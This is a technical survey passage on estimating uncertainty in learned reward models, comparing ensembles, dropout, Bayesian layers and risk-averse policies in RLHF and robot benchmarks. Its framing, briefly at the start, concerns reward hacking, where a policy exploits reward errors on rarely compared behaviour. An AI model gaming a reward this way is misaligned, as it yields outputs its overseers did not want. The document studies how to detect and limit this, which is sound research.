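Pessimistic scoring requires an estimate of how uncertain each reward is. A formula gives this estimate when the rewards are stored in a table or depend on a few fixed features. Applying the formula to all the weights of a large neural network takes too much computation, so researchers approximate the uncertainty, and the approximation can be small exactly where the reward is wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) excludes this possibility by assuming that some function of the uncertainty bounds the error in the reward. That assumption needs to be tested on real reward models.

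### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble consists of several reward models that start from different random weights and learn from the same comparisons. The average of their predictions serves as the reward, and the standard deviation serves as the uncertainty. The models should agree where many comparisons constrain them and differ elsewhere, so the standard deviation can in principle show where data is scarce.

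How well it does so depends on the training. Suppose the comparisons carry information $I$ about a reward gap, and each model pays a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(g-g_0)^2$ for moving the gap away from its own random starting value $g_0$. If the starting values have variance $1/\lambda$, the variance of the fitted gaps is approximately

$$\frac{\lambda}{(\lambda+I)^2}\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad\frac{1}{\lambda+I}$$

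for a Bayesian posterior with the same prior. The two agree when there are no comparisons. After 100 evenly matched comparisons, with $\lambda=0.1$, the ensemble has a standard deviation of 0.013 and the posterior 0.20. Giving each model a different random resample of the comparisons supplies roughly the missing part. If every model is instead pulled towards zero, they all arrive at the same gap, and the spread disappears even for a trajectory with one comparison.

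*RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods, uses a penalty of the first kind to keep the models different. It adds a second penalty that centres the rewards on zero, because the comparisons do not determine each model's zero point.

Training several complete language models takes a lot of compute. Freezing one language model and training many small heads on its output takes less, but all the heads then share the same features. If those features don't distinguish a dangerous answer from a polite refusal, the heads can all give the dangerous answer a similar reward, so its estimated uncertainty is low. Low-rank adapters (LoRA), small trainable additions to each layer, let the features differ too, but take more compute than training only the heads.

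Dropout needs only one network. It switches off random units on each pass, and the spread of the predictions over many passes serves as the uncertainty estimate. For a single weight $w$ on one feature, with a 30% chance of dropping the feature and the usual rescaling when it stays, the standard deviation is $0.65w$, whether the network learned $w$ from one comparison or from a thousand. Training can change how a larger network distributes information over its units, but nothing ensures that the spread reflects the amount of data.

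### Bayesian inference over part of the network

Another approach freezes all but the last layer, which makes the reward linear in the features $z$. A Laplace approximation then fits a Gaussian distribution to the posterior over the last layer's weights. Its inverse covariance is

$$H=\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)\,x_kx_k^\top+\lambda I$$

where $x_k$ is the difference in features between the two responses of comparison $k$, and $I$ is now the identity matrix. Apart from the prior term $\lambda I$, this is the matrix in the earlier formula for the variance of a predicted gap. The method therefore responds directly to scarce data, and it costs little more than one matrix. Errors in the frozen features remain invisible to it.

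*RewardUQ* leaves out the factor $p_k(1-p_k)$ to save computation, so each comparison counts as one unit of information even though it carries at most a quarter of a unit. Where data are plentiful, this makes the standard deviation at most half of what it should be.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) goes beyond the last layer with a method called PreferenceEKF. The method first trains a network on eight labelled pairs and saves 200 snapshots of the weights during training. It extracts 200 directions from these snapshots and describes every later network by its position along them. In the main experiments, this reduces roughly 5,000 weights to 200 numbers.

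An extended Kalman filter maintains a Gaussian distribution over the 200 numbers. For each new comparison, it predicts the probability of the label, shifts the distribution in proportion to the prediction error, and narrows it in the direction that the comparison tested. The distribution stays wide for untested behaviour only if that behaviour depends on one of the 200 directions, because the filter treats everything outside them as known.

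The filter also weights comparisons incorrectly. The variance of a preference label is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair, but the filter uses a constant 0.07. It therefore counts one evenly matched comparison as at least 3.6 comparisons, and gives a comparison where one trajectory has a 99% chance of being preferred less than a third of its proper weight. Zhou and Biyik chose the constant by tuning and found that the results were sensitive to it.

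### Outputs that predict a variance

A reward model can also output both a mean and a variance, as UA-PbRL's does. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) built an early version for language models in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*. They trained the network on ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, and it learns a Gaussian distribution that makes those ratings probable.

If a thousand ratings of one response have a standard deviation of 1, the best-fitting predicted standard deviation is also 1. If the response has only one rating, the best fit places the mean on that rating and shrinks the variance to zero. A network flexible enough to learn each response separately would therefore predict the least uncertainty where it has the least data. In practice, generalisation from other responses prevents this.

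The variance is harder to determine from comparisons than from ratings. *RewardUQ* explains that random variation in the rewards pulls the predicted preference towards 0.5. A 60–40 split fits a constant reward gap of 0.41, but it fits an average gap of 1 equally well if the gap varies with a standard deviation of about 3.6. More comparisons of the same pair can't distinguish these two cases. The extra output needs almost no extra computation, but it measures noise in the labels.

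Lou and colleagues therefore add an ensemble of three such models and use the largest disagreement between them as the measure of missing knowledge.

### Four methods under the same test

*RewardUQ* compares an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 random masks, and the Bayesian last layer. The dropout version uses direct preference optimisation and calculates the reward from how much training changed the probability of a response.

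The networks are Qwen 3 general language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork reward models. The Skywork models start from Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters and are trained further on about 26 million preference pairs. LoRA ensembles and dropout needed too much computing power above 4 billion parameters. The training sets were UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 comparisons, a Skywork set with 77,000 and a Tulu 3 set with 273,000. The final test was RewardBench, a separate benchmark that covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

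Each method gives every response an interval, and a prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, 60 of them confidently, and makes five of its 20 errors confidently. The ranking score in *RewardUQ* is then

$$\frac{60}{80+0.2\cdot 20}-\frac{5}{20+0.2\cdot 80}=0.58$$

The score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident errors. The factor 0.2 sets how far overall accuracy counts alongside confidence.

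To measure calibration, *RewardUQ* groups pairs of responses by the predicted probability that the first response wins. Among predictions of about 0.8, the first response should win about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed win rate. *RewardUQ* also measures whether the observed win rates stay within the predicted bounds. This second measure penalises only bounds that are too narrow, so a model with extremely wide bounds would score perfectly.

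The Bayesian last layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The starting network mattered more than the method. Both methods with frozen features did much better with a Skywork model than with a general Qwen model, where they fell behind the two methods that also train the features. Larger networks brought diminishing gains, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Calibration errors mostly stayed below 0.10, so calibration did little to distinguish the methods.

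The best starting networks had already been trained on 26 million comparisons, far more than any of the three training sets contains. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the additional preference data. The uncertainty estimates don't count that earlier data as evidence, since the matrix $H$ sums over only the comparisons in the later training set.

Judging confidence by whether two intervals overlap can also make a prediction count as unconfident when the models agree on it. Suppose one model in an ensemble scores two responses at 5 and 4, and another scores them at −5 and −6. Both models put the first response ahead by 1, but each response's scores have a standard deviation of about 7, so the intervals overlap. The centring penalty is meant to prevent this, but the search for the best settings switched it off for three of the ten starting networks. The Bayesian last layer has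 the same problem because it calculates uncertainty from a response's own features instead of the difference between two responses. Zhu and colleagues needed their reference vector for this reason.

*RewardUQ* averages its results over the benchmark's categories. It doesn't sort test pairs by how many similar comparisons the training set contains, so it can't show whether the uncertain rewards belong to rarely compared trajectories.

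### Sixty-eight comparisons in simulated control

Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated tasks, including running robots, a hand twirling a pen, and mazes. After the eight initial labels, each method received 60 more, on pairs of 50-step segments. They simulated the labels from the true rewards with a Bradley-Terry model, which made about 5–15% of the labels wrong. In one version the method picked its own pairs from a pool of 150,000, and in the other it received random pairs, which is closer to an offline dataset.

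The four baselines were an ensemble of five networks, dropout, a Laplace approximation over all the weights, and random sampling from the posterior of the last layer. Over 12 random seeds, PreferenceEKF predicted held-out preferences significantly better than the first three and about as well as last-layer sampling. PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes per run, compared with 13 hours for last-layer sampling, mainly because the filter processes each label once, while the baselines reprocess all earlier labels.

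A model that always predicts 0.5 has an average log-likelihood of −0.69. In a smaller experiment with 100 sampled models per method, PreferenceEKF scored −0.26, the ensemble −0.31 and dropout −0.72, so dropout did no better than guessing. With five models per method, PreferenceEKF scored −0.22 and the ensemble fell to −0.52, so the ensemble's size explains only part of its poor result.

There is less evidence on calibration. On one walking task with three seeds, PreferenceEKF had the lowest expected calibration error but came second to the ensemble on the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling also do better in diagrams that combine all the tasks.

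Zhou and Biyik then trained policies on the average reward of the sampled models. These policies performed about equally well whichever method supplied the rewards, and matched or came slightly below policies trained on the true reward. Averaging discards the disagreement between samples, so this comparison tests the mean reward but doesn't show whether the uncertainty estimates are useful.

With labels from human crowdworkers, no method predicted preferences well. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers wanted different things, which a single Gaussian belief can't represent. People may also not judge a segment by its total reward, as Knox and colleagues argue. The computer-generated labels are based exactly on total reward, so every method's model of the judge is correct for those labels.

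The likelihood curves show how predictions improve as the total number of labels grows from 8 to 68, but Zhou and Biyik don't break down the errors by how often a segment, or one like it, appeared in the comparisons.

### Disagreement that looks like missing data

A predicted preference near 0.5 can reflect lasting disagreement as well as missing data. Repeated judgements of the same behaviour help separate the two, because their variation measures disagreement directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* measures this variation separately from disagreement within an ensemble, though the networks in its ensemble predict future reward.

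Lou and colleagues used arithmetic as a stand-in for unfamiliar data, to test whether their uncertainty estimates reflect missing knowledge. Disagreement in the ensemble rose sharply, as they had hoped, but the predicted variance also rose, even though it is meant to capture variation in human judgement. They chose arithmetic because language models are bad at it, but that doesn't mean it is rare in the training data. The test doesn't separate three possible causes of the higher estimates: a task can be hard to rate, hard for the network or rare in the data.

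In a second test, on 2,000 held-out prompts, discarding the predictions with high uncertainty increased accuracy, so the estimates carry some information about errors. But discarding pairs on which people disagree would also increase accuracy, even if the reward model predicted their average preference perfectly.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) multiplies the reward gap by a number that depends on the rater's characteristics, such as age and familiarity with language models. This multiplier is large for careful raters and near zero for careless ones. A 60–40 split implies a gap of 0.41 if the multiplier is 1, but 0.81 if it is 0.5. Not knowing the multiplier therefore makes the reward less certain, and the paper's intervals widen to allow for this. A standard model that ignores differences between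 raters can therefore be overconfident.

In simulations with three reward features, the nominal 95% intervals for four rewards contained the true value in about 92–95% of trials, and the intervals became shorter as the number of comparisons rose from 200 to 600. This confirms that the statistical method works when the model is correct. Like Zhou and Biyik's experiments, the simulations varied the total number of comparisons, not the number involving a particular response.

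Liu and colleagues also applied the method to real answers, with a reward model fitted to judgements from a dataset of 1,500 people. Two film reviews scored 0.494 and 0.472, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18. The interval is probably too wide. Liu and colleagues treated the errors in the two scores as independent because different language models wrote the reviews, but both scores came from the same estimated weights and so share some error. When two answers have similar features, most of that shared error cancels in the difference.

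### Error against the number of comparisons

If under-sampling makes rewards unreliable, reward errors should grow as the number of nearby comparisons falls, and a good uncertainty estimate should grow with them. One could test this by removing a topic from a preference dataset, then training a reward model with 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 of its comparisons restored, and measuring the reward error and estimated uncertainty on that topic each time. Since only the amount of data changes, rater disagreement and topic difficulty couldn't explain the result.

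Each test pair would need many labels. If people prefer a response 73% of the time, one label gives almost no information about whether a prediction of 0.6 or 0.8 is closer to the true rate. Measuring that rate with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 80 labels. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, which may be why studies report averages over thousands of pairs instead.

One could instead sort the test pairs in an existing dataset by their distance from the training comparisons. A network other than the reward model should compute this distance, because the reward model's own features may place a rare answer close to the training answers.

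### Held-out pairs and the behaviour of a new policy

Like accuracy, calibration on held-out pairs can miss errors on rarely compared options. In the three-option example of Zhu and colleagues, the false certainty that option 3 beats option 1 adds 0.73/1,000, or about 0.0007, to the expected calibration error. *RewardUQ* accepted settings with an error of up to 0.05 on its validation data, about 70 times as much, so a reward model could pass that check and still lead a policy to choose the worst option every time.

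Calibrated intervals also become unreliable when a policy selects responses by their scores (the winner's curse), even if those responses come from the same source as the held-out pairs. Suppose true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and each score adds an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1. An interval of 1.96 either side of the score then contains the true reward for 95% of random responses. If a policy writes 100 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, that score averages about 3.5, and on average half of it is error. The same interval contains the true reward of the selected response only about 60% of the time. A correct prior would remove this bias by halving every score, but it would have to fit the responses that the new policy writes.

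Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, offer intervals with a formal guarantee. Their reward model predicts several quantiles of the reward, and conformal prediction uses held-out examples to decide how many of the ranges between quantiles an interval must include. For a 95% guarantee, it widens the intervals until they contain at least 95% of the held-out rewards. The guarantee holds for a new response only if it is exchangeable with the held-out examples, meaning that their order carries no information. Yet Pan and colleagues motivate the method by noting that a policy in training produces responses outside the reward model's training distribution, and the guarantee doesn't apply to those responses.

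Even when responses are exchangeable, the 95% coverage is an average over all of them, so the intervals could fail for every response in a group that makes up 3% of the data. Pan and colleagues prove a stronger result for individual responses, but it assumes that the predicted quantiles approach the true ones, which is least likely where data are scarce.

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) studies models that predict whether a partly written solution will end correctly. It separates their error under the policy that supplied the training data from the error that a change of policy adds. When a weaker policy completed the solutions, the predictions were too high on average, on both familiar and unfamiliar problems. Some of this overestimation is specific to partial solutions, because a weaker policy is less likely to finish them correctly.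 The reward of a complete response doesn't depend on which policy wrote it, so the effect may differ in size for preference models.

RewardBench comes from a different source than the training comparisons in *RewardUQ*, so it is a harder test than an ordinary held-out set. But its responses don't come from a policy optimized against the reward model being tested. Testing that case would require training a policy against the reward model, collecting new human comparisons of the policy's responses, and checking the reported uncertainty against those comparisons.

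## Simulated tasks built to contain rarely compared trajectories

Xu and colleagues tested UA-PbRL on simulated robots with two routes to a goal. One route crosses a noisy region, so recordings of it are more varied and more of them should be rarely compared. They measured where the trained policy goes and how well it performs in its worst episodes. The results therefore depend on both the learned rewards and how the policy uses them.

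### Training a policy to avoid bad episodes

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a critic, a network that predicts the average total reward, or return, that will follow an action. UA-PbRL uses a distributional critic, which predicts 32 quantiles of the return instead of its average. To learn the 10% quantile, for example, training penalises overestimates about nine times as heavily as underestimates, so the prediction settles where a tenth of the returns lie below it. Each update draws a reward from the reward model's Gaussian distribution and adds a predicted return for the next state. The predicted returns therefore vary with the drawn rewards, noise in the environment and randomness in the policy.

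The critic comes from Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, who call their method CODAC. A critic trained on fixed recordings can overrate an action that they rarely contain, and the policy then chooses that action. CODAC adds a conservative penalty that lowers all the quantiles of such actions. In the version that Ma and colleagues analyse, the penalty grows with

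$$\frac{\mu(a\mid s)-\hat\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi(a\mid s)}$$

where $\mu$ is the probability that the new policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\hat\pi$ is that action's share in the recordings. If the new policy takes an action half the time, the factor is 0 when the recordings do the same and 9 when they contain it only 5% of the time. The penalty depends on how often the recordings contain an action, not on how many comparisons involve it.

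The policy maximises conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst 10% of episodes. Suppose the short route earns 70 in nine episodes out of ten and −60 in the tenth, and the long route always earns 50. The short route has the higher mean, 57 against 50, so a risk-neutral policy takes it. Its CVaR is −60, against 50 for the long route, so a policy that maximises CVaR takes the long route.

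CVaR is harder to optimise than a mean because the best action depends on what the episode has already earned. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, note that an action can look less risky at one point in an episode and more risky at another. Choosing the action with the best CVaR at every step doesn't solve this. Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that it optimises neither the CVaR of the whole episode nor a risk measure applied step by step, according to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026). UA-PbRL adopts their remedy, which adds a running target $q$ to the state:

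$$a=\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[-\max(0,\;q-\theta_\xi(s,a))\big],\qquad q_{t+1}=\frac{q_t-r_t}{\gamma}$$

Here $\theta_\xi(s,a)$ is the predicted quantile at level $\xi$ and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The policy picks the action with the smallest expected shortfall below the target. Suppose there is no discount, the target is 50, and the robot has earned 20, so it needs 30 more. A certain 30 has no shortfall, while an even chance of 60 or 10 has an expected shortfall of 10, so the robot takes the certain 30. If it had earned 40, neither option could fall short, so the two would be equally good.

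### The tasks and the methods compared

The three PointMaze tasks use the same layouts as the three Gridworlds, but the robot is a ball that moves continuously. Each step in the noisy region adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Xu and colleagues recorded 30 trajectories from a policy that crosses the region and 30 from one that goes around it. They then simulated 2,000 comparisons of 100-step segments, in which the short, noisy route won 60% of the time, as in Gridworld.

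In the other two tasks, a four-legged Ant and a three-segment Swimmer must cross open ground with a noisy circle in the middle. Two agents, one trained for mean return and the other for CVaR, supplied 100 recordings each. The 5,000 simulated labels come from a fixed rule instead of random sampling. The segment with the higher true reward wins if the difference exceeds 10, and otherwise the one with more steps in the noisy circle does.

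The labels in all these tasks therefore favour the noisy region to some extent, but the evaluation counts every step inside it as a violation. A policy that avoids the region goes against part of the preferences in the labels. Whether avoiding it is an improvement depends on the true rewards the policy earns.

It's also unclear how scarce the comparisons are. In PointMaze, 60 recordings fill 4,000 places in the comparisons, so each recording is used about 67 times on average. An episode lasts at most 600 steps, so an average 100-step stretch appears at least 11 times. About half the places go to recordings of the noisy route. A network that generalises across the noisy region could learn the region's average reward about as well as the safe route's, although it would learn less about any particular path through the noise. Xu and colleagues counted comparisons only in Gridworld and assumed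 the same imbalance carries over.

The standard method in these tests fits rewards by maximum likelihood and trains a risk-neutral policy with conservative Q-learning, which applies a similar offline penalty to average returns. Two other baselines use an ensemble of five reward models, one with a risk-neutral policy and the other with a risk-averse one. Contrastive preference learning trains the policy directly from the comparisons, without a reward model. The noise stays on during testing. Each result averages four random seeds with 100 test episodes each, so the worst-10% score for each seed is the average of its ten worst episodes.

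### Gridworld

In the first Gridworld layout, the reward model learned a reward of about −0.05 per step on the safe route, with a standard deviation of 0.002. In the noisy area, the learned reward is close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. The noisy route therefore has a higher average reward and a wider spread, and Xu and colleagues report that the risk-averse policy takes the safe route.

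These rewards don't fully explain that choice. The model draws each step's reward independently, so the noisy route's total over 12 steps has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of 0.28. Its worst 10% of totals therefore average −0.49, which is still higher than the safe route's 12-step total of −0.62. If a single error affected all 12 steps equally, the noisy route's worst 10% would average −1.7 and the safe route would be the better choice. Something else probably contributes, such as the conservative penalty or errors that the network's dropout makes similar across steps.

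Xu and colleagues also raised the noisy route's chance of winning a comparison from 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.8. The gap in average reward grew, while the difference in variance stayed about the same. They conclude that the variance comes mainly from the offline dataset. The result suggests that the variance isn't caused by how strongly the judge prefers one route. But the noise and the number of comparisons both stayed fixed, so either could be the source of the variance.

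### PointMaze

The table compares UA-PbRL with the standard method and the risk-averse ensemble.

| Layout | Method | Mean reward | Worst-10% reward | Steps in noisy region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | 30.8 | −60.0 | 272.7 |
| 1 | Risk-averse ensemble | 25.0 | −60.0 | 172.3 |
| 1 | UA-PbRL | 32.6 | −16.6 | 86.1 |
| 2 | Standard | 63.2 | 42.3 | 121.2 |
| 2 | Risk-averse ensemble | 65.8 | 48.3 | 98.0 |
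| 2 | UA-PbRL | 65.4 | 53.1 | 5.2 |
| 3 | Standard | 64.2 | 22.7 | 71.1 |
| 3 | Risk-averse ensemble | 67.7 | 19.2 | 53.7 |
| 3 | UA-PbRL | 70.3 | 48.9 | 27.7 |

The result is clearest in Layout 2, where UA-PbRL rarely enters the noisy region and loses no mean reward. Its ten worst episodes average 50.8 steps there and account for almost all of the total, so the other 90 hardly enter it. The difference in steps from the standard method is far larger than the standard deviations, which are 7.3 and 5.9. The gain over the ensemble in worst-10% reward, 53.1 against 48.3, is too small to be reliable with four seeds.

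In layout 1, UA-PbRL's standard deviations are at least as large as its averages: 33.5 for the mean reward, 58.9 for the worst-10% reward and 86.4 for the steps in the noisy region. Some training runs probably learned to avoid the region and others didn't, so the average of 86 steps may not describe a typical run. Contrastive preference learning had the highest mean reward in this layout, 47.6, but spent 310 steps in the noisy region.

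In layout 3, UA-PbRL has a better average than the ensemble on every measure. But UA-PbRL averages 27.7 steps with a standard deviation of 33.1, and the ensemble averages 53.7 with a standard deviation of 47.0, so four seeds are too few to establish a difference between them.

### Ant and Swimmer

The reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal, plus a small bonus for speed. An Ant that never left its starting point would score about −3,400 over a full episode, and a Swimmer about −5,700. Xu and colleagues added three variants here. One trains a policy on the standard rewards with the CODAC critic. The other two are versions of UA-PbRL, one with a uniform prior ($\alpha=\beta=1$) instead of the learned Beta prior and one with a risk-neutral policy.

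| Task | Method | Mean reward | Worst-10% reward | Steps in noisy region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Standard | −1,815 | −3,092 | 58.4 |
| Ant | Standard rewards, CODAC critic | −1,583 | −2,922 | 68.5 |
| Ant | Risk-averse ensemble | −1,677 | −2,592 | 51.2 |
| Ant | UA-PbRL, uniform prior | −2,061 | −2,577 | 44.4 |
| Ant | UA-PbRL, risk-neutral | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53.2 |
| Ant | UA-PbRL | −1,896 | −2,215 | 21.8 |
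| Swimmer | Standard | −2,822 | −4,513 | 332.9 |
| Swimmer | Standard rewards, CODAC critic | −2,698 | −4,316 | 316.7 |
| Swimmer | Risk-averse ensemble | −2,791 | −3,792 | 220.1 |
| Swimmer | UA-PbRL, uniform prior | −2,711 | −3,856 | 252.4 |
| Swimmer | UA-PbRL, risk-neutral | −2,575 | −4,070 | 230.8 |
| Swimmer | UA-PbRL | −2,913 | −3,498 | 113.6 |

In both tasks, UA-PbRL has the highest reward in the worst 10% of episodes and spends the fewest steps in the noisy region, but its mean reward is lower than that of some other methods. In Swimmer, its mean is the lowest of all the methods, while contrastive preference learning has the highest, −2,498. In Ant, the standard method's worst episodes score not much better than standing still. UA-PbRL's worst episodes score almost 900 points higher than the standard method's, though its mean is about 80 points lower.

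The two reduced versions of UA-PbRL help to separate the effect of the learned prior from that of risk aversion. The Ant spends 21.8 steps in the noisy region under the full method, 53.2 without risk aversion, and 44.4 with a uniform prior instead of the learned one. In Swimmer, the same two changes add 117 and 139 steps. Either change loses most of UA-PbRL's advantage over the ensemble in Ant and all of it in Swimmer.

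The learned prior may affect behaviour through average rewards as well as uncertainty. A risk-neutral policy ignores the spread of returns, yet the risk-neutral UA-PbRL Swimmer spends 231 steps in the noisy region, compared with 317 for standard rewards with the CODAC critic. If that baseline is also risk-neutral, which Xu and colleagues do not specify, the difference must come from the average rewards. Shrinkage could explain the difference, because the labels favour the noisy region and a prior lowers the rewards of trajectories that win but are rarely compared.

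Xu and colleagues also varied the share of episodes, counted from the worst, that the Ant's policy was trained to improve. Its steps in the noisy region fell from 53.2 with all episodes to 30.1 with the worst 20%, 21.8 with the worst 10% and 19.1 with the worst 5%. Reward in the worst 10% of episodes was highest at the 10% setting and fell to −2,420 at the 5% setting, so more caution didn't always improve the worst episodes. They used the 10% setting in the other experiments because it balanced reward against violations in these test episodes, but a strictly offline learner wouldn't have test episodes to guide that choice.

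### Labels from people

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues replace the simulated judge with public human labels for two robots, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, from the D4RL collection of recorded behaviour. The robots' movements are deterministic, so the team created risk by adding random penalties to the true reward. HalfCheetah loses 70 points with probability 0.1 at each step above a speed limit, and Walker2d loses 30 with the same probability when it leans too far. "Replay" recordings come from a partly trained agent's experience, while "expert" recordings mix expert and weaker behaviour.

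| Recordings | Worst-10% reward: standard | Ensemble | UA-PbRL | Steps over the limit: standard | Ensemble | UA-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d replay | 223 | 407 | 659 | 46.3 | 10.7 | 0.0 |
| Walker2d expert | 270 | 601 | 932 | 55.5 | 12.4 | 13.3 |
| HalfCheetah replay | −438 | 96 | 177 | 83.4 | 44.1 | 17.1 |
| HalfCheetah expert | 134 | 152 | 184 | 105.5 | 62.0 | 49.0 |

The ensemble in the table is the risk-averse one. UA-PbRL also has the highest mean reward on three of the four datasets, and it nearly matches the standard method on the fourth, HalfCheetah expert (551 against 553). The worst-10% scores on that dataset have standard deviations of about 50 to 60, so the differences between them are not reliable.

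These tests come closer to isolating the effect of scarcity than the tasks with noisy regions do. The people labelled recordings of the original tasks, which had no penalties, so a learner could not find out about the penalties from the labels or the recorded movements. Xu and colleagues attribute the advantage to uncertainty in the learned rewards for fast running and steep leaning, which are rare in the recordings. The weak result on HalfCheetah expert fits this explanation, since expert recordings probably contain plenty of fast running.

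A policy that moved slowly for any other reason would also score well. The HalfCheetah penalty averages 7 points per step, and the robot's ordinary reward is roughly its speed. Running at 5 when the limit is 4 therefore gives a net reward of about −2 per step, so even a risk-neutral agent that knew the true reward would slow down. The appendix doesn't include the versions with a uniform prior or a risk-neutral policy, so its results don't show which part of UA-PbRL makes the robots cautious.

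### Scarcity and noise in the same place

In Gridworld, PointMaze, Ant and Swimmer, the region with noisy movement is also the one whose recordings are supposed to be rarely compared, so a policy that avoids it may be responding to the noise or to the lack of comparisons. Xu and colleagues' 2024 workshop paper describes the agent as avoiding states with "significant stochasticity", whereas the 2025 paper refers to states with high uncertainty.

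CVaR doesn't distinguish the two. Rigter and colleagues analyse a case in which environmental noise has standard deviation $\sigma_A$ and uncertainty from missing data has standard deviation $\sigma_E$. If both are Gaussian and measured in units of return, the worst-10% average is

$$\text{mean}-1.75\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

Noise of 3 with uncertainty of 4 therefore gives the same score as noise of 4 with uncertainty of 3. Rigter and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an agent should avoid a likely bad outcome whatever its cause. They illustrate it with a one-step problem in which noise and uncertainty are high for different actions. The ordinary critic gives its highest value to an action outside the data, and the action that looks best within the data has noisy outcomes. The CVaR critic gives its highest value to neither. The cause may not matter to someone who only wants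 a cautious robot, but more comparisons would help only if the cause is missing data.

A risk-averse policy can avoid a region even when there is no uncertainty about preferences. Ma and colleagues gave CODAC the true rewards in navigation tasks where crossing a region occasionally brings a large penalty. In their point-mass task, the risk-neutral version spent 108 steps in the region over 100 test episodes, and the risk-averse CVaR version spent none. In their Ant task, the total fell from 936 steps with the risk-neutral version to 348 with the CVaR version.

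Noise alone doesn't explain all of UA-PbRL's advantage. The version with a uniform prior is also risk-averse and trains on the same noisy recordings, yet its Ant spends twice as long in the region, so the additional avoidance must come from the reward model. But the reward model may not be detecting scarce comparisons, because irregular movements could widen its predicted variance regardless of the number of labels. *RewardUQ* points out that the preference probability in the Bradley-Terry model already includes the randomness of the labels, so any remaining uncertainty in the reward should come from missing data. UA-PbRL's predicted variance doesn't necessarily reflect only missing data.

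A simple check would be to set the reward variance to zero while keeping the average learned rewards and the risk-averse policy. If the policy still avoided the region, the predicted uncertainty wouldn't be the reason.

A fuller experiment would use four corridors of equal length and true reward, two with noisy movement and two without. In each pair, one corridor's recordings would get many comparisons and the other's only a few. All four would have the same number of recordings, so that the conservative penalty didn't favour corridors with more data. A policy that responds to a lack of comparisons should avoid the noise-free corridor with few comparisons, then start using it as more are added. If the policy responds to noise instead, it should avoid both noisy corridors however many comparisons they have. Measuring the reward variance in each corridor would show whether the reward model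 or the critic causes the avoidance.

As of December 2026, no published study of preference learning appears to have run this experiment. The closest work concerns uncertainty about an environment whose rewards are known. Valdettaro and Faisal (2024), in *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, split the variance of the return $G$ over possible environments $M$:

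$$\mathrm{Var}(G)=\mathrm{Var}_M\big(\mathbb{E}[G\mid M]\big)+\mathbb{E}_M\big(\mathrm{Var}[G\mid M]\big)$$

The first term measures missing data and goes to zero as data accumulate, but the second measures noise and may not. The same split would work for a learned reward if $M$ stood for the possible reward functions.

*Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (2021) tests the two kinds of uncertainty in separate gridworlds, one without noise and one with wind. The two kinds partly coincide in the windy world because the agent kept falling off a cliff, so it visited the states beyond it less often. Valdettaro and Faisal also found that this method's estimates don't respond consistently to additional data.

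Later preference studies have varied label quality instead. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* adds 10% to 30% noise to ratings from simulated annotators. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the type and amount of label noise. On one robot-arm task with uniformly random errors, a method's average return fell from 667 at 10% noise to 40 at 40%. Neither study isolates the effect of having few comparisons.

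## Standard offline benchmarks: how much does a wrong reward matter?

On many standard benchmarks, a policy does almost as well when its training data contain no reward information, even though reward errors can ruin a policy in theory. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is accurate. Policies can do well without reward information because of how offline algorithms treat the recordings, but this gives only limited protection against reward errors on rarely compared trajectories.

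### Training without a reward

Shin and colleagues took 17 datasets from D4RL and replaced every reward with zero or with the dataset's average reward. They tried four offline algorithms. The table shows true rewards, averaged over three seeds, for policies trained with one of them, advantage-weighted regression.

| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
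| Hopper medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| HalfCheetah expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| HalfCheetah random | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 |
| Maze2D medium | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |
| Traffic merging | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 |

Hopper is a one-legged robot that must move forward without falling. Its "medium" recordings come from a moderately skilled agent. Advantage-weighted regression imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that earned more reward than expected. If all rewards are zero, all the weights are equal and the policy copies the recordings, which is enough when the recordings are good.

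A constant reward can even carry useful information. An episode in Hopper ends when the robot falls, so a fixed positive reward per step gives longer episodes a higher total reward. This probably explains why the average reward beat the zero reward on all five Hopper datasets.

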